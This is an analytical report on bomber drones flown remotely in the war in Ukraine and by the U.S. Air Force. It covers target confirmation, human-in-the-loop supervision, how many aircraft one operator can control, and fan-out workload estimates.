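# One Operator, Many Bomber Drones: Remote Supervision, Target Confirmation and Accountability

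## What is a bomber drone flown from a bunker?

A bomber drone is an uncrewed aircraft meant to drop munitions and return for another flight. These drones have become common in the war in Ukraine since 2022, and their pilots may sit in an underground room or an office hundreds of kilometres from the front, watching the ground through the aircraft's camera. Some Ukrainian units let software fly the routine parts of the mission so that one pilot can handle several aircraft. Armies want remote piloting and automation because trained people are scarce and drone operators near the front are in great danger. Both also change the conditions under which a person decides that a shape on a screen is a legitimate target, and make it harder to say who is responsible for a wrong decision.

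### The aircraft

A bomber drone is meant to return from its mission, whereas a one-way attack drone carries its explosive into the target and is destroyed there. Most Ukrainian bomber drones are multicopters, larger versions of the hobby quadcopter, and engineers adapted the first ones from farm machines that spread fertiliser. Russian soldiers call them all "Baba Yaga", after the witch of Slavic folklore. According to *Putin Exposed by Ukraine's Wicked Witches*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, most have six or more rotors and could at first carry about 15 kg up to 20 km. Newer models that resupply troops carry as much as 40 kg over 35–40 km. The Vampire, one of the best-known bombers, now costs about $8,500, down from about $20,000 in 2022. Figures for the drones' own weight are harder to find, but Vernon (2025), in *Imagining the Drone Air Force*, put the class at around 25–50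 kg.

The United States has started to buy similar aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon adds 'bombers' to Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reports that officials asked industry in July for "reusable bomber/dropper platforms" with a mission range of 15–30 km and a payload of 8 kg or more. The officials assume most will weigh 55 pounds (25 kg) or less before loading.

One-way attack drones range from very small to fairly large. A first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers into a vehicle or a soldier by watching its camera feed, could fly about 12 km in 2024. PBS's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit responsible for high-profile strikes* reported that the Beaver, a Ukrainian long-range model, weighs 200 pounds (about 90 kg) and can travel up to 600 miles (about 970 km). Vernon gives $50,000 as a low price for a long-range propeller-driven drone.

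*FPV drones get all the attention*, from Euromaidan Press, puts the price of a bomber at 16 times that of a typical FPV drone, or about $530 for the FPV if the bomber costs $8,500. It still judges the bomber cheaper per mission and payload, but that depends on how long the bomber lasts. The makers of the Nemesis, another Ukrainian bomber, said in Ukrainska Pravda's *"Baba Yaga" is on fire!* (2024) that an average drone lasted 10 or 11 sorties. At that rate an $8,500 bomber costs about $800 a sortie, more than one FPV drone, and saves money only because it usually carries three or four munitions. Some aircraft on short routes near the front have flown 200 sorties or more, which makes them clearly cheaper than FPV drones. Small American drones cost more than Ukrainian FPVs. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* gives a price of $5,000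 each in the first round of orders, falling to $2,300 in the last.

The MQ-9 Reaper, the large American aircraft that many people picture when they hear "military drone", also meets the definition because it releases weapons and returns. But hardly anyone calls it a bomber drone, and it is on a much larger scale. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet lists a wingspan of 66 feet (20 m), a maximum take-off weight of 10,500 pounds (4,760 kg) and a range of 1,150 miles (1,850 km). A set of four, with sensors, a control station and a satellite link, cost $56.5 million in 2011 dollars. Vernon considers such aircraft obsolete wherever the enemy has working air defences, because they are expensive and easy to shoot down.

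The most important difference for the decision to strike is how long the pilot can watch the target. A Reaper can stay airborne for 27 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*, so its crew can watch one house for most of a day. The pilot of a battery-powered multicopter at the edge of its range has only minutes to watch.

### The control station and its links

A ground control station is the room, screens and links from which a crew controls an uncrewed aircraft. The Reaper's station resembles a cockpit, with flight controls, a map and several video screens. A Ukrainian heavy drone needs much less equipment. The Orion unit, which flies Vampires by satellite, lists a laptop, a control unit and a secure internet connection in *Orion unit begins testing Vampire drone control from any point on planet*. One of its pilots completed a supply flight from more than 1,100 km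 away.

Some stations are literally bunkers. In a report carried by the Kyiv Post, AFP journalists met Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, in an underground post with walls of screens showing drone footage, maps and scoreboards of destroyed targets. Brovdi said that his forces' attacks on Russia had made him a priority target and driven him underground. Distance protects a pilot from artillery, but a known command post far from the front can still be a target for long-range strikes.

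The station sends commands to the aircraft, which sends back video and readings such as position and battery level. A direct radio link needs a clear path between antenna and aircraft, and beyond a distance called the radio horizon, hills or the curve of the Earth block that path. This limit causes the most trouble when a drone descends, which is often when the pilot most needs a good picture. A satellite link avoids the problem by relaying the signal from above.

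Ukraine relies mostly on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, for that link. Musk has not allowed Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes inside Russia, and The Irish Times' *Ukraine seeks Musk's go-ahead to use Starlink-equipped drones inside Russia* (2026) reports that President Zelenskiy asked Donald Trump to intervene. In February 2026 Musk blocked the Russian military's unauthorised use of Starlink, which quickly weakened Russian attacks, according to Ukrainian accounts.

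### Why pilots left the launch site

Pavlo Yelizarov, the founder of Lasar's Group, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, was a television producer who joined the Territorial Defence Forces after the full-scale invasion and took more than ten colleagues with him. The studio's technicians called the group's drones primitive and attached a Starlink terminal to one. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Given the choice of a drone or a tank* (2026), Yelizarov dates the first remotely flown take-off to 6 May 2022 and says the drone could now drop almost to ground level far from its pilot without losing the video.

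Yuriy-Phoenix, an officer of the unit, recalled in LB.ua's *How UAV pilot training has evolved over four years of war* that flights began at 3–5 km and later extended to 10–25 km. The unit now flies 35 km on a round trip, and 65 km one way if the target justifies it. In 2025 the unit had 1,300 members, and 90 to 100 crews prepared drones each night, as Censor.NET reported in *Lasar's Group*. By May 2026 Yelizarov counted about 1,900 members.

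Units soon had a second reason to move, which was safety. Orion's officers say Russian forces learned early to treat drone pilots as a priority target and attacked their positions with artillery, FPV drones and aerial bombs. The unit looked for a way to pull its pilots back, and in autumn 2025 it found engineers who could fit satellite control to the Vampire.

Distance also widens the pool of recruits. The chief of staff at a command post of the 412th Nemesis Regiment, alias Vito, said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Fighting in the Matrix* (2025) that many of his pilots were IT specialists without combat experience who would have found the front line very hard. The pilots also get better at the job because they survive.

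Remote control takes the pilot out of danger, but a launch crew still has to carry the aircraft to a field and remains at risk. Interceptor drones, which shoot down other drones, now divide the work in the same way. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Shoots Down Russian Drones From Miles Away* (2026) notes that ground teams must still assemble, position and prepare each one.

Some crews still fly from near the launch site. Ukrainska Pravda's *A night with Baba Yaga* (2025) describes three soldiers who flew their bomber from a nearby house, each able to act as operator or navigator. In 2024 the makers of the Vampire defended this approach, arguing that a crew near the front can react as the situation changes, which is much harder for a pilot hundreds of kilometres away. Little more than a year later, Orion was flying the Vampire from western Ukraine. The objection still applies, because a distant pilot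 knows only what the camera, the map and other people's reports provide.

The U.S. Air Force organises its Reapers on the same principle, which it calls remote split operations. A launch-and-recovery crew at a forward airfield handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link, and a mission crew in the United States flies the rest by satellite. The basic mission crew is a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras and guides the weapons. A mission intelligence coordinator joins them when needed and connects them with analysts elsewhere. Each aircraft therefore has at least two people assigned to it, so one can keep watching the camera feed while the other flies.

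### One sortie, stage by stage

A bomber drone's sortie has eight stages: planning, launch, transit, search, confirmation, release, damage check and return. Planning, search, confirmation, release and the damage check require human judgement about the target. Launch takes manual skill. Software can handle most of transit and return. Ukrainska Pravda's reporters saw how these stages work in practice when they spent a night in Vito's command post in 2025 and watched crews pursue two targets.

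The main target was a mansion in an occupied town. Drones had filmed soldiers milling around it and loading vehicles by day, with checkpoints at the entrance, and the regiment concluded that it housed a Russian command post of at least battalion level. During planning, reconnaissance crews and front-line brigades report what they have seen, staff plot it on an electronic map, and planners choose targets according to the weather and available aircraft. People other than the pilot therefore made the first and perhaps most important judgement about the target before any bomber took off. Yuriy-Phoenix describes strike pilots depending on others in the same way at Lasar's Group, where reconnaissance pilots may fly for three hours to find a target.

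The ground crew loads the munitions and launches the drone. When a Russian tank appeared on another unit's video feed that night, the crew had to swap the drone's load for anti-armour munitions in the dark, which took seven or eight minutes. The flight to the tank, some 20 km away, would have taken about ten more. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* gives a flight time of more than 25 minutes each way for Lasar's Group, whose targets can lie 35–60 km from the launch site. Pilots spend most of their time on transit, the stage that needs the least thought.

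The crew then searches for the target. On the first flight to the mansion, the soldier guiding the drone could not find the house in the night image, though reconnaissance had filmed it by day. The drone circled for a while and went back for new batteries. The crew found the house on the second flight.

Target confirmation is a person's judgement, from sensor imagery and other information, that an object is the intended and lawful target. For the mansion it meant matching a daytime film to a black-and-white night picture of the same roof. The tank posed a different problem, that of recognising a kind of object. A scout saw a white rectangle crossing the screen and insisted that it was a tank, and the picture sharpened and proved him right. But the reporters also describe a room full of hunter's excitement, with Lasar's Group after the same vehicle, and those are poor conditions for second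 thoughts. (Someone else's FPV drone hit the tank first. It drove off damaged or not, and the Nemesis crew never caught it.)

Release authority is the power to permit a drop, and someone other than the pilot can hold it. On the third flight to the mansion, Vito called for the drop, a soldier on the planning team followed its progress, and a distant pilot pressed the button. The munition stuck, then fell and missed the hole that earlier bombs had made in the roof.

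The damage check relies on the same camera. Vito's team saw a burning roof on camera and inferred that nobody would be living there any more. Yelizarov distinguishes targets that his unit has "hit" from those it has "destroyed", and says that it has logged the coordinates, the target, the drone's serial number and a video clip for its strikes since the early days. Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed strikes, so they have a motive to keep such footage. An investigator would also ask for it first after a wrong strike.

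The return is mostly flying, and the only real decision is when to turn back. The crew chasing the tank considered continuing at the risk of losing the drone, but turned back with less than 20% of the drone's battery left.

### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, the system releases no weapon until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system may act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, perhaps because another aircraft needs attention, the strike goes ahead only in the on-the-loop arrangement.

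The Nemesis flights had a human in the loop in the plainest sense, since a pilot pressed the button. The term doesn't specify how long the pilot looked, how good the picture was, or how much others had decided beforehand. Software adds to what is decided before the pilot acts. The Pentagon's July request lists automated target recognition as a desired feature. Such software can propose a target for a person to approve or, with a human on the loop, attack it unless someone objects.

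Lasar's Group already uses route-planning software to assign up to five bombers to one pilot, who connects to each for a few minutes to line up the strike. The software handles the tedious work, but the pilot still approves every drop. Whether that approval is an adequate check depends on how many aircraft one person can supervise before target search and confirmation suffer, and on how reliably a final look at the image catches earlier mistakes by people or software.

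## How many aircraft does one operator control today?

One operator usually controls one aircraft. Most of the cheap drones flying in Ukraine have an operator each, according to *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, and a large American drone normally has its own crew. Some Ukrainian units now give one operator three to five aircraft in combat, and a few have gone up to eight. The much larger figures in news reports, such as 25, 100 or 690, come from tests, plans and software limits. These numbers are operator-to-aircraft ratios, meaning how many aircraft one operator supervises at the same time. They leave out the people who plan the missions and launch and repair the aircraft, so crew size has to be counted separately.

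### Four Predators, one pilot

The U.S. Air Force tried to raise the ratio two decades ago with the MQ-1 Predator, an older and smaller relative of the Reaper that carried two Hellfire missiles. In September 2005, testers in southern Nevada had one pilot fly two Predators at once, and two days later four. The U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* reports that the pilot could attack a target with one aircraft while the other three flew nearby on standby, and that each Predator kept its own sensor operator. The Air Force called this multi-aircraft control.

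The system became operational in March 2006, and a crew soon used it on a mission supporting the war in Iraq. Dumboski (2006) reported in *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* that pilots were learning it on real missions. They had started with one or two aircraft, had reached three by July, and expected to reach four by January 2007. The squadron's director of operations liked the system because it allowed more sorties per pilot and per ground control station, and the squadron could have only a limited number of stations.

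The practice of one pilot controlling several Predators does not seem to have spread far. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman, then the Air Force's military deputy for acquisition, told an industry symposium that the service had one console, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which a pilot could handle four Predators. In May 2009 the chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, described the normal arrangement as one Predator, one crew and one ground control station. SatNews (2009) quotes him calling this "a very Neanderthal way of operating". He believed that one crew could operate several Predators.

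Part of the explanation is that the aircraft had too little automation. A former Pentagon official criticised the Air Force for leaving automatic landing off its Predators, some of which crashed because of human error. Schwartz replied that the Air Force had to choose what to install first, and that it chose sensors because soldiers were "going through doors and windows".

The pilot's workload was probably the greater obstacle. McGrogan and Schneider's 2011 master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, simulated everything a Predator pilot has to do during a shift and scored how much the tasks competed for attention. Working Predator pilots helped check the model and set a threshold of 60, above which performance may suffer over a long period. With one or two aircraft on quiet surveillance, the simulated pilot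 spent 91% of the time below 25 and never crossed the threshold. With four quiet aircraft, the pilot was over it 21% of the time. When the simulation added a dynamic event such as a strike, scores regularly passed 100 because tasks overlapped and the pilot had to talk to more people.

These are a model's predictions, and workload is only a rough guide to mistakes. But the designers of a prototype control station seem to have expected the same problem. They added a second pilot's seat so that an on-call pilot could take over one or more aircraft in an emergency or a fast-moving situation. One operator could therefore control four aircraft only while little was happening, and closer to one when somebody had to decide whether to fire.

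The Air Force tried again with the Reaper in December 2023, when one crew at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico controlled three Reapers through a single interface. Givens, in *Understanding AFSOC's Adaptive Airborne Enterprise*, describes this as a step towards letting one crew run several types of drone, and calls one crew per aircraft the status quo. The crew flew the three aircraft together for only about 30 minutes, and ordinary stations handled the take-offs and landings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

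### In combat over Ukraine

Lasar's Group, which assigns up to five bombers to one pilot, relies on the same idea as the Predator designers, that most of the aircraft need no pilot most of the time. The Predators could be left alone because they were circling. The bombers can be left alone because they are on their way somewhere. A target 25 minutes from the launch site costs a pilot at least 50 minutes of transit for a few minutes of attack. For a raid by five bombers, each with its own pilot, that adds up to more than four hours of pilots' time, and route-planning software can save nearly all of it. (Fan-out, a formula that estimates the largest number of vehicles one person can handle, rests on the same comparison between the time an aircraft needs attention and the time it does not.)

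According to Euromaidan Press, the bombing runs come one after another, so the pilot attacks with one aircraft at a time. Five aircraft per pilot is the maximum, and the average may well be lower. Yuriy-Phoenix told LB.ua that software from the unit's programmers helps pilots drop more accurately under certain conditions, and that a pilot learns to use these functions in half an hour.

Supply flights now also use one-to-many control, in which an operator gives tasks to several aircraft and software does the routine flying. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published on 6 November, describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with one click and flies by hand only in the final minutes.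 The "Da Vinci Wolves", an assault battalion among the first to use the system regularly, doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry doesn't say how many drones each operator controls, and the number can't be worked out from the doubled deliveries, because a unit can deliver more by flying more drones or by flying more often. Cargo flights are also an easier case than bombing runs, because the unit knows who will receive the cargo.

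Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine, sells software that automates more of the attack. On a typical mission, one drone scouts and two bombers attack. The operator marks a search area and orders the attack once the scout has found a target. The software then chooses which bomber goes first and when each one releases its munitions. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, cites a Wall Street Journal report in which an officer said his unit had used the system more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight, and the largest test had involved 25. At one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network.

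Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, has a system called Pasika ("apiary") for one-way FPV drones. The drones fly themselves to an area and circle there until the operator identifies targets and tells them to strike. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard praised Pasika for stopping massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, reprinted from a 2026 Economist article. Sine also automates reconnaissance flights. A small quadcopter flies to its observation point, works for 30 to 40 minutes and returns, while the pilot only turns the camera. The company's chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, says reconnaissance makes up 70–80% of the current need for autonomy, according to Euromaidan Press, citing the defence outlet Oboronka.

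Sources disagree on how common this is. The Decoder wrote that Ukraine "now routinely deploys" swarms, and *Drone Swarms Go to War* called them a battlefield staple. Both articles, like Cherevko's, summarise the same Wall Street Journal report, so they count as one piece of evidence. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025) noted at the time that some defence outlets described Swarmer's technology as in regular use and others as in testing.

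*The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 RUSI commentary by research fellow Robert Tollast, concludes that nobody has used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for the Ukrainian armed forces, said in July that swarming software "exists, but it is not combat proven yet" (Rozouvan, 2026, *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*).

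Part of the disagreement is about what "swarm" means. Pavlenko uses it for drones that coordinate a strike without an operator's involvement, and Tollast uses it for groups that react to new situations by themselves. Tollast suggests "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" as a better name for what exists today, and that name fits three drones under one Swarmer operator well.

The sceptics have the better evidence on scale. The officer's 100-odd uses are about as many missions as Lasar's Group prepares in one night. Swarmer's own totals are far larger. In Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*, its chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, claimed more than 70,000 operations, and by spring 2026 the figure was above 100,000. But these totals don't show how many drones flew on each mission, and a company that floated on the Nasdaq in March has reason to quote large numbers.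 *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Kupriienko himself said cooperative autonomy had not yet become widespread.

### Tests, plans and a connection limit

Swarmer's figure of 690 drones seems to be a connection limit. Kryzhanivska (2025) described it as the number of units that could connect to the system at the same time, which the company could raise if necessary. Kupriienko now presents it as the size that one swarm can reach, split into groups. The largest flight Swarmer has reported is still the test with 25 drones, although it was preparing one with 100 in September 2025. Its more recent work uses smaller groups, of ten or more FPV drones.

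Flying many drones from one station is not new. Researchers at the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 from one ground station in 2015, and a year later a fighter jet released about 100 small Perdix drones in a demonstration. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has since run a field trial with 100 robots. None of these operators had to pick out a target from video and approve a bomb for it, so these figures aren't comparable to the five bombers of Lasar's Group.

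Demonstrations can also involve more operators than they appear to. At one in Britain, each of the eight quadcopters in a swarm had its own human pilot. The organisers told Janes that this was a safety requirement for the day and would not apply in a real operation. Even if so, the event did not test whether one person could manage all eight.

The Pentagon has two current projects. In January 2026 it released a video from one, Swarm Forge, in which several FPV drones hit targets in quick succession. The operator selected a target, and software from the American company Auterion handled the rest of the attack. The other, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, also began in January and is meant to let one operator command a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), published on 20 November by the Russian state news agency Sputnik,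 quotes a Pentagon statement that the programme has "advanced". It does not say how many vehicles one operator would control, and the results will come after the programme ends.

The U.S. Air Force plans to fly uncrewed jets, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft, alongside crewed fighters, but the number per fighter is a planning assumption. In March 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, spoke of two for each of 200 future fighters and 300 F-35s, or 1,000 in all. He was estimating how many jets to buy, so the two-to-one ratio is weak evidence of how many a pilot can supervise while also flying a fighter.

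The Russian state arms company Rostec says that one operator could control up to ten attack drones with a system based on its Supercam aircraft, according to United24 Media's *Russia Develops Coordinated Drone Swarm System Based on Supercam UAVs*. Pavlenko said in July that Russian forces had not yet achieved swarming, and that they struggled to bring more than ten piloted drones to a distant target at once.

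| System | Aircraft per operator | Others in the crew | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator, multi-aircraft control | Up to 4 | One sensor operator per aircraft | Tests in 2005, operational in 2006, not normal practice in 2009 | Dumboski; SatNews |
| Reaper, single control interface | 3 for one crew | Separate stations for take-off and landing | Demonstration, December 2023 | Givens |
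| Lasar's Group heavy bombers | Up to 5 | Launch and reconnaissance crews | Combat use, August 2026 | Euromaidan Press |
| Ukrainian cargo drones | Several, no figure | No figure | Regular supply flights, November 2026 | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
| Swarmer | Usually 3, up to 8 | Planner and navigator | Combat use, scale in dispute; test with 25 | Cherevko |
| Pasika (one-way FPV drones) | Several, no figure | No figure | Small-scale combat use, 2026 | The Straits Times |
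| Swarm Forge (one-way FPV drones) | Several, no figure | No figure | Test, January 2026 | The Straits Times |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator | "Mixed fleet", no figure | No figure | In development, November 2026 | Sputnik |
| Rostec system | Up to 10 | No figure | Manufacturer's claim | United24 Media |

### Who counts as the crew?

A Swarmer mission with one operator and three drones has one person per drone once the planner and navigator are counted. That is still far fewer than the nine people Swarmer's users say the same job takes without the software. But much of the reduction comes from shrinking the crew around each drone, so "one person controls a swarm" describes it poorly.

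The figure of three people per mission also leaves out the people who prepare the aircraft. OODA Loop's *The Robots Are Coming* (2024) describes an early Swarmer test in which a former army officer planned to run three scouts and two bombers by himself. Five engineers took about 20 minutes to prepare the drones, so the test involved six people for five aircraft. Front-line units have practised more since then, but they still need a ground team. Tollast lists drivers and specialists in communications, bomb assembly, electronic warfare and engineering supporting each Ukrainian operator, and The Straits Times reports that even a small drone can take up to six people to control and maintain.

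Keeping an aircraft in the air around the clock takes still more people. Air Combat Command's *RQ-1/MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (Retired)* lists about 55 people for four Predators and their station on deployed 24-hour operations, or about 14 per aircraft. Richard Drake, in his guest commentary for RUSI, puts the number for older types of drone at up to 150–200 each, including maintenance crews, relief pilots and targeting staff. An Air Force reservist who volunteered to fly Predators told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a remotely piloted aircraft needs more people per sortie than a crewed one, because fresh crews can keep taking over until the fuel runs out. Lasar's Group had 1,300 members in 2025 and 90 to 100 crews at work each night, or 13 to 14 members per crew, a cruder count that comes close to the Predator figure.

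Giving each pilot more aircraft can reduce the total crew by much less than the ratio suggests. Under multi-aircraft control, Predators shared a pilot, but each still needed its own sensor operator and mission intelligence coordinator. Four Predators sharing one pilot would therefore have needed nine people on duty instead of 12, a reduction of only a quarter.

When assessing the risk of mistakes about targets, the most useful count is the number of aircraft that attack on one decision. At Lasar's Group it is one. With Swarmer, a single order can send both bombers, each carrying up to 25 small bombs, and they keep attacking until the software judges that they have destroyed the target. A mistake in that order could do far more harm than a mistake over a single drop, even though Swarmer usually has fewer aircraft per operator than Lasar's Group.

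### Fewer pilots, and sometimes more technicians

Ukrainian developers automate mainly because Ukraine has fewer people to draw on than Russia. Drake adds that a new operator of a traditional remotely piloted weapon needs three to four weeks of training, and then has to keep up with software, sensors and radios that may change every six to 12 weeks. If one person handles several aircraft, an army can add drones without adding pilots at the same rate, and fewer people have to work near the front. Kupriienko describes Swarmer's goal as replacing all drone operators.

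The Air Force made a similar case with staffing estimates. In the briefing *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047*, Mathewson (2009), the colonel who led the service's drone task force, estimated that 50 round-the-clock patrols required 570 pilots, with ten per patrol and 70 more to fly aircraft to and from their stations. Multi-aircraft control would cut this to 250, with each control station running two patrols and one aircraft in transit. Automating half the patrols would cut it to 150, of whom only 25 would watch the automated half. At the briefing's rate of ten pilots to keep one seat filled day and night, those 25 would fill two or three seats, and the pilot in each would have to watch about ten patrols, far more than in the Predator tests.

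In McGrogan and Schneider's simulation, assigning two aircraft to each pilot reduced the number of pilots by 45%, three by 60% and four by 67%. Most of the savings therefore come from the second aircraft, while the workload results get much worse at three and four. These figures cover only pilots, and they assume that a pilot can manage each ratio, which is doubtful given their own model.

Automation also makes drones more expensive. Chulyk estimates that an FPV drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000–3,000, compared with about $700 for one that a pilot flies at night with target-lock software. An army short of people may accept that price, but less readily if the automation needs more people. Some of it does, according to Yevhen Lesin of the Nemesis brigade, whose remarks Euromaidan Press also took from Oboronka. Lesin expects interceptor drones to become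 "fire and forget" weapons but warned against autonomy for its own sake. He gave the example of launching drones automatically from ground robots, which creates technical problems and takes more people than it saves. Extra technicians at the launch site could also undo some of the safety that units gained by moving pilots to the rear.

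## What limits the number of aircraft one operator can supervise?

The operator's attention limits how many aircraft one person can supervise, and the fan-out formula gives a rough estimate of that number. For the heavy bombers of Lasar's Group, it gives about 18 aircraft per pilot if each strike takes three minutes, and six if the pilot spends ten minutes examining each target. Both figures are too high in practice, largely because several aircraft may need the pilot at the same time.

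### The fan-out formula

The calculation comes from research on ground robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, looked for a way to measure how much of a person's attention a robot takes up. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator does something else. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. One cycle lasts NT + IT, so the robot takes up IT / (NT + IT) of the operator's time. If that share is a quarter, four robots take up all of it. Dividing 1 by the share therefore gives the largest number of robots one person can handle, the fan-out:

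fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain the "+ 1" by counting how many interaction times fit into one neglect time. If three fit, the operator can deal with three other robots while the first works alone, for a total of four. With a fifth, the first would run out of useful work before the operator returned.

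In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood give two extreme cases. A car needs its driver almost all the time, so its neglect time is close to zero and one person can drive only one car. A manufacturing robot may run for months after a day of setup, so its fan-out is very large. Olsen and Wood also changed the formula slightly, dividing activity time by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching. It already includes any interaction during which the robot keeps moving, so the "+ 1" disappears.

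In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used this version for simulated drones that photograph buildings. From timings in trial runs, they estimated that each drone would need its pilot once every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.81 seconds, which gives a fan-out of about 10.6. Half of the interactions in that average were five-second checks at take-off, and the rest took 38 to 51 seconds.

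At ten drones, such a pilot would be busy 94% of the time. Earlier studies found that operators do significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time, and staying within that level would limit the pilot to about seven drones. Xu and colleagues call 10.6 drones an upper bound that depends on reliable automation, and consider five to ten more realistic.

### A worked example with bombers

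A similar estimate for Lasar's Group can start from the times that Euromaidan Press reported. Suppose that the flight takes exactly 25 minutes each way, that the ground crew reloads the aircraft in no time, and that the pilot needs three minutes at the target. Each bomber then flies unattended for 50 minutes between strikes:

fan-out = 50 / 3 + 1 = 17.7

This rounds to 18, although only 17 whole aircraft fit. If careful confirmation takes ten minutes, the result is 50 / 10 + 1 = 6. The three- and ten-minute figures are illustrative, not measurements of the unit's work, but ten minutes is a reasonable assumption. On the first Nemesis flight to the mansion, the crew circled for a while and never found the house.

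The result also depends heavily on distance. The Russian tank that the Nemesis crew chased was about ten minutes' flight away. At that range a bomber spends only 20 minutes unattended, and fan-out falls to 7.7 with three-minute strikes and to 3 with ten-minute ones. It falls because the aircraft come back sooner, not because the pilot is less skilled. Olsen and Goodrich noticed the same effect in their robots, whose neglect time they could increase by making them drive more slowly. A high fan-out may therefore reflect only long flight times.

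### Adding the time aircraft spend waiting

The simple formula describes an operator who turns to each aircraft the moment it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, considered three ways in which an aircraft may have to wait:

- **Waiting during the interaction.** The operator has turned to the aircraft but still has to understand the problem, choose a solution and send the command. The interaction time already includes this wait.
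- **Waiting in the queue.** The operator is busy with another aircraft.
- **Waiting unnoticed.** The operator has not realised that the aircraft needs attention.

Cummings and Mitchell add the queueing and unnoticed waits, together called WT, to the denominator:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In one simulation, 12 people each supervised four uncrewed aircraft on bombing missions. An aircraft waited an average of 81.5 seconds while the operator worked on its problem, 35 seconds in the queue, and 263.7 seconds because the operator had not noticed that it needed attention. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these times do not carry over to real missions, but their relative sizes are more informative. Unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Typically, a participant forgot to arm and fire at a target and left the aircraft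 circling, or let an aircraft fly into a dangerous area.

Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% cut came with the most automated version, a human-on-the-loop design in which the software armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Even with this version, which left little to do by hand, participants overlooked aircraft that needed them. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

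Waiting time greatly reduces fan-out in the bomber example. If each aircraft waits five minutes per strike, fan-out falls from 17.7 to 7.3 for three-minute strikes and from 6 to 4.3 for ten-minute strikes. The faster the pilot works, the larger the reduction, because the five-minute wait is longer relative to the strike.

This formula gives a cautious estimate. Cummings and Mitchell count the time an aircraft spends waiting while the operator is busy with another one, because the waiting aircraft does its job badly in the meantime. The length of the wait also depends on the number of aircraft, which is what the formula is meant to calculate, so a planner has to measure or assume the waits for a fleet of a certain size and then check whether the result supports that size. Cummings and Mitchell describe even their lower figure as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many aircraft a person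 could control.

### When the aircraft arrive together

If five bombers reach their targets at the same moment and one pilot handles the strikes in turn, the last bomber waits 12 minutes if each strike takes three minutes, or 40 if each takes ten. A multicopter that has flown 25 minutes to its target and needs another 25 to get home is unlikely to have the battery for a 40-minute wait. The pilot would then have to rush the strikes, send aircraft home with their munitions, or lose some of the aircraft.

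Aircraft may often have to wait for the pilot even when the average workload is low. With three-minute strikes, five bombers occupy the pilot for 15 minutes in a 53-minute cycle, or 28% of the time. But if each bomber arrives at a random moment in the cycle, the chance that they all arrive at least three minutes apart is (1 − 15/53)⁴, or about 26%. At least one aircraft would therefore have to wait in roughly three cycles out of four. With ten-minute strikes, the pilot is busy 83% of the time, and the chance that no aircraft waits is below one in a thousand.

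*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, estimates that ten robots would keep one shared operator busy for an average of 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It notes that these averages do not set an upper bound on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

For aircraft that arrive together, the time each can afford to wait takes the place of neglect time:

largest group = spare waiting time / interaction time + 1

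If several aircraft reach the target at once, each with ten minutes of spare battery, one pilot could handle four if each takes three minutes, but only two if each takes ten. The long flight out, which made the fan-out so high, no longer helps, and it may even reduce the number a pilot can handle because it uses up the battery.

The table puts the estimates side by side. All of them assume 50 unattended minutes per cycle.

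| Time per strike | Simple fan-out | Fan-out with 5 minutes of waiting | Aircraft that keep the pilot at most 70% busy | Wait for the last of five simultaneous arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 17.7 | 7.3 | 12 | 12 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 11 | 6 | 7 | 20 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 4.3 | 4 | 40 minutes |

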